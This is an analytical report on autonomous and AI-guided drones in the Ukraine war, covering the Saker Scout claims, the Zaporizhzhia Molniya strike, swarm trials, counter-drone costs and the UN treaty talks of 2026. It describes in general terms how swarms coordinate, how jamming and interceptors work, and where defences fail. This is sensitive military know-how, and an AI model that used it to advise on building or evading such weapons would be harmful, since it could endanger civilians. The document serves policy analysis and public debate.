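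Ukraine's defence ministry had announced its approval of the Saker Scout on 4 September. According to Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat*, the ministry said the drone's software finds targets, even camouflaged ones, and sends their coordinates to a command post. People remain in charge of the attack, which FPV drones carry out using the coordinates.

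The company also confirmed that the Saker Scout had attacked without human oversight, though only on a "small scale". *New Scientist* ran the story a few days before *Forbes* and presented it as the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", according to The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*. The drones attacked vehicles, not people on foot, and there were no confirmed deaths. *New Scientist* considered such deaths "almost certain", which DailyAI restated as fact in its 2023 headline, *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine*.

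The main objection is that the claim came from Saker, the drone's maker, and an autonomous mode proven in combat would help it sell the drone. Weber wrote that a Ukrainian company had "officially confirmed" the use of autonomous weapons, but a company can't speak for the armed forces, and the ministry's description did not include such attacks. Pettyjohn found it hard to tell whether the Saker Scout could find and attack a target alone, and said she was "definitely on the skeptical side".

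Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* accepts that the drones were almost certainly killing soldiers inside the vehicles, but argues that the press had sensationalised this, since an artillery shell also kills people whom nobody has individually targeted. That is true of the deaths, but the way of choosing targets was new. A gun crew fires at a place that somebody has chosen, whereas the Saker Scout's software would choose the vehicle. The article's concern about false positives is more serious, because without an operator nobody can notice that the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

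Hambling's report depended on Saker telling the truth, but not on anyone having died, because under the definition used here an autonomous attack on an empty truck would still be the use of an autonomous weapon. Saker's claim was firmer than the one about the Kargu-2 in Libya, which the drone's manufacturer denied, but the people best placed to confirm Saker's claim also had the most to gain from it.

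### No revolution by June 2025

Twenty months later, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Most of the supposedly intelligent drones had machine vision, which could stay locked on a target, but a person still had to identify it. CSIS also concluded that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain".

The finding about scale is compatible with Hambling's 2023 report, since Saker had claimed only small-scale use. The CSIS conclusion is harder to reconcile with that report. CSIS was describing general practice and could have missed a few trials, but its researchers interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. If the Saker Scout did attack on its own in 2023, the practice had not spread. Hambling's March 2025 summary fits this reading, since it described AI-guided drones as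 still laboratory experiments eighteen months earlier, in September 2023.

The institute did find signs of change. In May 2025 a Ukrainian radio warfare expert described Russian drones with a range of up to 80 km that reportedly selected their own targets and needed no operator to authorise strikes. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in tests. That month Hambling reported that a Ukrainian company's GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 km, had made its first autonomous strikes. Euromaidan Press' summary of the *Forbes* report describes attack drones that find and destroy targets "without human control", on missions costing $10,000. As with the Saker Scout, the claim came from the developer, and the institute considered the system's real autonomy unclear.

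### The "Terminator mode" test

A June 2026 *New Scientist* report by Matthew Sparkes, not Hambling, claimed another first. Its source, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode", with instructions to destroy everything they found, and killed two Russian soldiers. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, on the Swiss news site Watson, adds that the drones destroyed a truck.

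Nobody watched the attack. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all", including video. According to AI Directory, the team sent piloted drones to look at the area afterwards, found "a couple" of dead soldiers and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. This may well be correct, but artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers near Bakhmut, and finding bodies later doesn't show which weapon killed them.

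Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the account potentially the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine deciding on its own to kill. The account gives a place and the number of drones and deaths, which is more detail than Saker had offered. But it again comes from a manufacturer with a commercial interest. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. As Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to.

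The test is weak support for Hambling's 2023 report. It makes it more plausible that Ukrainian companies were trying out autonomous attacks at the time and that the government kept quiet about them. It doesn't show that the Saker Scout could distinguish 64 kinds of object, because a drone set to destroy everything needs far less ability to tell objects apart. Kokhanovskyy's company did not repeat the test, which suggests that such attacks were not routine even a year after Saker's announcement.

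### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest evidence of an autonomous attack in this war comes from a Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a gas station, hit a wall nearby and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, but its software chose its target there, most likely the propane tanks.

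Investigators based this on wreckage from the strike and from other Molniya drones in the city. Meduza's summary of *NYT* (2026) lists the main evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it included images of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

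No single item would be enough to establish autonomous targeting. A drone without an antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates, and an Nvidia computer might only be helping it navigate. The code does point to autonomous targeting, but the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for information about it. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

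Even so, this is much better evidence than investigators had in Libya, because a drone with no antenna and no cable can't have an operator once it is in the air. Some of the Molniyas also failed to explode, so their computers survived. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

These deaths are a less clear case of software choosing to kill people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the victims died because the drone failed to steer around a building and never reached its target. Similar attacks may have happened elsewhere. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said in an interview reported by Gwara Media (2026) that AI-driven Russian drones of another type, the V2U, had attacked gas stations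 in Kharkiv in May.

The strike shows that by 2026 a cheap commercial computer could run an autonomous weapon, which fits Hambling's argument about consumer electronics. It can't confirm what the Saker Scout, a different drone from a different country, did three years earlier. If the Saker Scout had worked as well as its maker suggested, Ukraine would have had good reason to build it in large numbers. But in July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who had called autonomous weapons "logical and inevitable" in 2023, still described Ukraine's self-targeting systems as something its forces were testing in Crimea.

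## Swarms, defences and the question of a ban, 2020–2026

The Russian drones that flew towards Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently chose their own targets but sent one another no radio signals, so they were autonomous weapons but not a swarm. In the swarms that Ukraine and the United States have tried out, the drones coordinate with one another, but a person still decides what they attack. These swarms have so far been very small.

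### One commander, three drones

In 2025, reports appeared that three Ukrainian drones had approached Russian positions and decided themselves when to attack. In Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets*, Hambling described how such an attack works. One person supervises the whole group, and nobody pilots the individual drones. Reconnaissance drones first scout an area for possible targets, and the commander approves some of them. The attack drones then divide the approved targets among themselves so that they don't all hit the same one. A reconnaissance drone checks the damage, and more drones attack whatever has survived. The commander then confirms that the job is done and sends the drones home.

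A company called Swarmer made the software used in the Ukrainian attack. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, a typical mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs. Swarmer had successfully tested the software with 25 drones, was preparing a test with 100, and had designed it for up to 690.

The human operator sets the zone to search, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can call off the mission. The software decides when each bomber attacks, based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed. To limit interference from jamming, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, so an order to stop may come too late.

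The crew is an operator, a planner and a navigator, so three people fly three drones. The software doesn't yet save labour at this size, but it would if the same crew could fly 25.

*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine, but Robert Tollast of RUSI, a London defence think tank, wrote in 2026 that nobody had used them there on any meaningful scale. The figures support Tollast. One Ukrainian unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, but 100 missions with three drones each make only 300 flights, and Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024.

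Hambling told Forces News that combining AI with drones had proved harder than people expected, and that this was why reports of AI swarms in combat were only then emerging. This seems to conflict with his 2021 report of an AI-guided Israeli swarm over Gaza. The difference may be that the Israeli drones mainly searched, while Swarmer's also drop the bombs. He found it plausible that Russia was using swarms too, probably slightly less advanced ones, but had seen no "solid evidence" of it.

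### American swarms

American researchers had flown much larger groups years earlier. Tollast writes that experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 took weeks to plan and relied on a computer on the ground. A study the following year predicted that even with perfect autonomy, nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles. By 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School was controlling 50 drones from one ground station, and in late 2016 an F-18 jet released about 100 small, unarmed drones called Perdix. "They are going to do their own thing," said an Air Force official who oversaw that programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

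Armed swarms have taken longer to develop. In June 2020 Hambling reported in *Forbes* that the US Army was working on a lethal drone swarm to destroy tanks (AviationPros, *U.S. Army's New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction*). More than five years later, the Pentagon was celebrating a demonstration with only four drones.

On 8 January 2026, as part of a Pentagon project called Swarm Forge, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four FPV drones at a column of inflatable tanks, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). Some of the drones carried plastic explosives. A single operator commanded the group, and one drone led the other three to their targets, which exploded almost together. Officials called it the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning the first to attack with live explosives.

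When asked, a defence official did not say whether or how the drones had used AI. The tanks stood in the open, so the demonstration tested coordination and timing more than the ability to find targets. If the other three drones depended on the leader, an enemy could have stopped the attack by shooting down the leader.

The Pentagon later addressed that weakness by asking companies for swarms with decentralised control, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* reports. It invited them to a trial in June 2026 with at least four drones in the air at once, and wanted swarms that could complete a whole mission autonomously, from finding a target to destroying it. It asked for "minimal operator intervention" but also for "meaningful human command". The two are compatible if a commander approves each target, as in Hambling's description. But a commander who approves only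 the mission, and lets the software choose the targets, is using an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon also admitted that the United States "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use large numbers of cheap, coordinated drones.

### Why expensive missiles lose to cheap drones

In a 2020 interview, Hambling mentioned a Patriot missile, worth about $3 million, that he believed Israel had fired at a small quadcopter. The missile worked, but no defender can afford to use missiles this way often.

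Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones that cost $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. The defender has 20 missiles at $3 million each, worth $60 million. Even if every missile hits, 80 drones get through. Another 80 missiles would cost $240 million.

Spending $3 million to stop a drone, however cheap, can still make sense if it saves a $100 million aircraft. Defenders are limited more by how many missiles they have ready to fire. Tollast expects an attack by dozens of drones would quickly exhaust Arena, a Russian system that protects armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming weapons. He thinks a single platoon in some French units may eventually have several hundred FPV drones.

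Some missile systems also struggle to detect small drones. Hambling cited the 2019 attack on the Abqaiq oil plant in Saudi Arabia, where he said about 20 crude drones put the plant out of action despite its modern defences. The Patriot system there was designed for fast, high-flying targets, and a small, slow drone can look like a bird on radar. He thought Israel's Iron Dome was better suited to a range of threats.

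### Jamming, guns, lasers and interceptors

Jamming is much cheaper. When a consumer drone loses contact with its pilot, it normally flies back to where it started, and if the jammer also blocks satellite navigation, it lands where it is. Terminal guidance and autonomous targeting reduce the effect. However, Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, pointed out that an enemy can also disrupt the messages between the drones in a swarm, a weakness not shared by drones that don't communicate with one another.

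Gun ammunition is cheap, but small drones are hard to see and hit. The American Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20 mm cannon, works well against missiles. However, the rounds that miss fall to the ground, which is a serious problem near a town.

Lasers avoid this problem and cost almost nothing per shot. Hambling said in 2020 that systems of 10 to 30 kilowatts, too weak to harm a tank, were "quite deadly against small drones". But the laser equipment is very expensive, and he questioned how many drones a laser could destroy before the rest overran it. High-power microwaves burn out a drone's electronics and had done well in tests. Hambling did not know how easily an attacker could shield drones against microwaves, which might also damage the defender's electronics.

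Interceptor drones, which are built to destroy other drones in flight, bring the defender's costs much closer to the attacker's. If, in the same example, an interceptor costs $3,000 and it takes two to stop each attacking drone, the defender spends $600,000 to stop all 100. That is six times what the attacker spent, but far less than the $300 million that 100 missiles would cost. But interceptors first have to find and catch their targets. Hambling expected the result to depend on software, with smart interceptors anticipating the attackers' moves and smart attackers evading them. In 2025 he predicted that it would not take "very long at all" before swarms fought other swarms.

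By then Hambling rated the other defences more highly. According to the 2015 launch announcement for *Swarm Troopers*, almost all existing countermeasures failed against small drones. Five years later he called jamming "quite cheap and quite effective" against commercial drones and praised the precision of lasers. But he still thought the defences of the time could not cope with large numbers. China had shown a vehicle that could launch 48 drones, and he said 200 launched together from several such vehicles would "completely overwhelm" existing air defences.

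Experience since then supports the softer view of individual drones. Choussat (2026) writes that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, a figure that includes drones that break down or lose their way as well as those intercepted. These losses may not matter much, because at that rate an attacker needs four drones for each one that arrives, and four $1,000 drones are still cheap. The swarms in Ukraine have been too small to test whether a large one would overwhelm a modern defence.

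### Would a capable swarm still be cheap?

Hambling's argument depends on swarms staying cheap as they become more capable. Jack Watling, a senior fellow at RUSI, doubts they will. He says in RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?* that armed forces might hold back from swarms that hunt individual people more because of the expense than for ethical reasons. Each drone would have to recognise a person, process the data, communicate with the others and find its way around a city. Kallenborn also expected better software, longer range and larger payloads to raise costs, which could cancel some of the advantage of using drones.

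Tollast disagrees about the parts, writing that the computers, cameras and laser sensors that drones need for autonomous navigation have become cheap enough for armies to treat them like ammunition. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars, which supports his claim.

But cheap parts don't fully resolve Watling's objection. His example was a swarm that picks out individuals in a city, which is much harder than attacking tanks in open country or flying to a gas station and choosing something there. The small size of the swarms in Ukraine also suggests that the difficulty lies in making the drones work together reliably, which lower component prices alone won't solve. For simpler military swarms, though, Hambling's case about consumer electronics looks stronger than it did in 2015.

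### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

If swarms become cheap and large, governments will have to decide whether to restrict them. Kallenborn argued in his 2020 paper that armed, fully autonomous swarms already belong with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A very large swarm could kill great numbers of people. It would probably have to choose its own targets, because no person could keep up with it. Its software could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

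A commander who spent ten seconds approving each of 10,000 targets would need almost 28 hours, which supports the claim that nobody could keep up. The commander could approve targets in batches, but would then know very little about each one.

The weakest part of the argument is the label "weapon of mass destruction". Kallenborn cites a study that found 20 definitions of the term in use within the US government. A definition based on the type of weapon leaves out anything new, while one based only on the number of deaths would include the hijacked airliners of 11 September 2001. Kallenborn therefore combines two criteria, mass harm and the inability to spare civilians. But poor target recognition is a fault of the software, and a swarm that could recognise only radars or warships would fit his description less well.

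Classing these swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under existing treaties that ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit. It might also increase support for military intervention if they were used. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17% of Americans wanted their country to intervene militarily in Syria, but 63% would have supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people. Kallenborn expected swarms to be a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons because so many defences against them exist.

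In his June 2020 article, Hambling wrote that the argument might have seemed purely theoretical, except that the US Army's planned swarm matched Kallenborn's description. But that swarm was meant to attack tanks, so calling it a weapon of mass destruction assumes that someone could turn it against people.

Kallenborn kept the classification in his later chapter *Swarming Drones*, but he has doubted that a broad ban on autonomous weapons is achievable. Ceasefire.ca's *Swarming military drones bring new urgency to push for killer robot ban* lists the narrower measures he proposed in 2021: talks on rules specifically for swarms, international sharing of defences against them, and UN Security Council action to stop terrorists from acquiring swarms. These measures could cover a swarm like Swarmer's, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not, because a person orders the strikes. He expects some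 countries to need such rules sooner than others. In *A Plague on the Horizon*, Kallenborn (2024) predicts that some states will race to build massive armed swarms while others may never develop sophisticated ones.

### What Hambling says about a ban

Hambling took no position on a ban in his interviews of 2020 and 2025. In 2020 he reported that there were arguments for controlling large armed swarms in the same way as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He explained that people were worried because a nuclear weapon requires an advanced scientific establishment, whereas anyone can buy drones and software and add explosives. But he did not say whether he favoured such controls or thought they would work. In 2025 he predicted a "drone swarm arms race", but did not say that governments should let it happen.

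The stronger statements in his October 2023 *Forbes* report on the Saker Scout came from other people. According to DroneXL, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said that "the pace of technology far outstrips the pace of diplomacy", and expected the pressures of war to push both sides towards autonomous weapons. The report also included an earlier statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, that such weapons were the "logical and inevitable" future of drones. Fedorov was speaking for a country that needed these weapons, and Scharre was predicting that armies would adopt them, without saying whether they should.

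The same observation can be used to argue for a treaty. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador at the UN weapons talks in November 2026, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil was one of the countries proposing negotiations.

### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike. This makes it hard to check beforehand that an attack is lawful and to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

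Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) develops the second point in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a particular attack. If a commander gives a drone only a category of target and jamming then cuts the link, nobody sees which targets the drone selects. A court might find that the commander had not intended the deaths that followed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that puts enforceable duties on states and makes weapons manufacturers liable.

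Opponents reply that existing law makes a commander responsible for deploying a weapon and for taking precautions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's own example, the Zaporizhzhia strike, partly supports them. People had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and a court could judge that choice without knowing how the software picked out a tank. The gap in the law is clearer for drones that search a wide area, such as those in Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test near Bakhmut.

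### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules.

Support for a treaty was growing before the conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for one, counted more than 70 states as supporters. In September, an expert group finished three years of work with a report that had been "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating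 a legally binding ban by November.

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook. The United States instead proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a mix of binding and non-binding parts.

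Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the final days. Most states initially backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the protocol had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the prohibitions had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the final text supports this account.

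States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The instrument could be binding or optional. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss are partly right, because states have agreed to draft something specific. But Russia and the United States can each still veto the draft.

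Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons reached in the same way would probably not bind them either.
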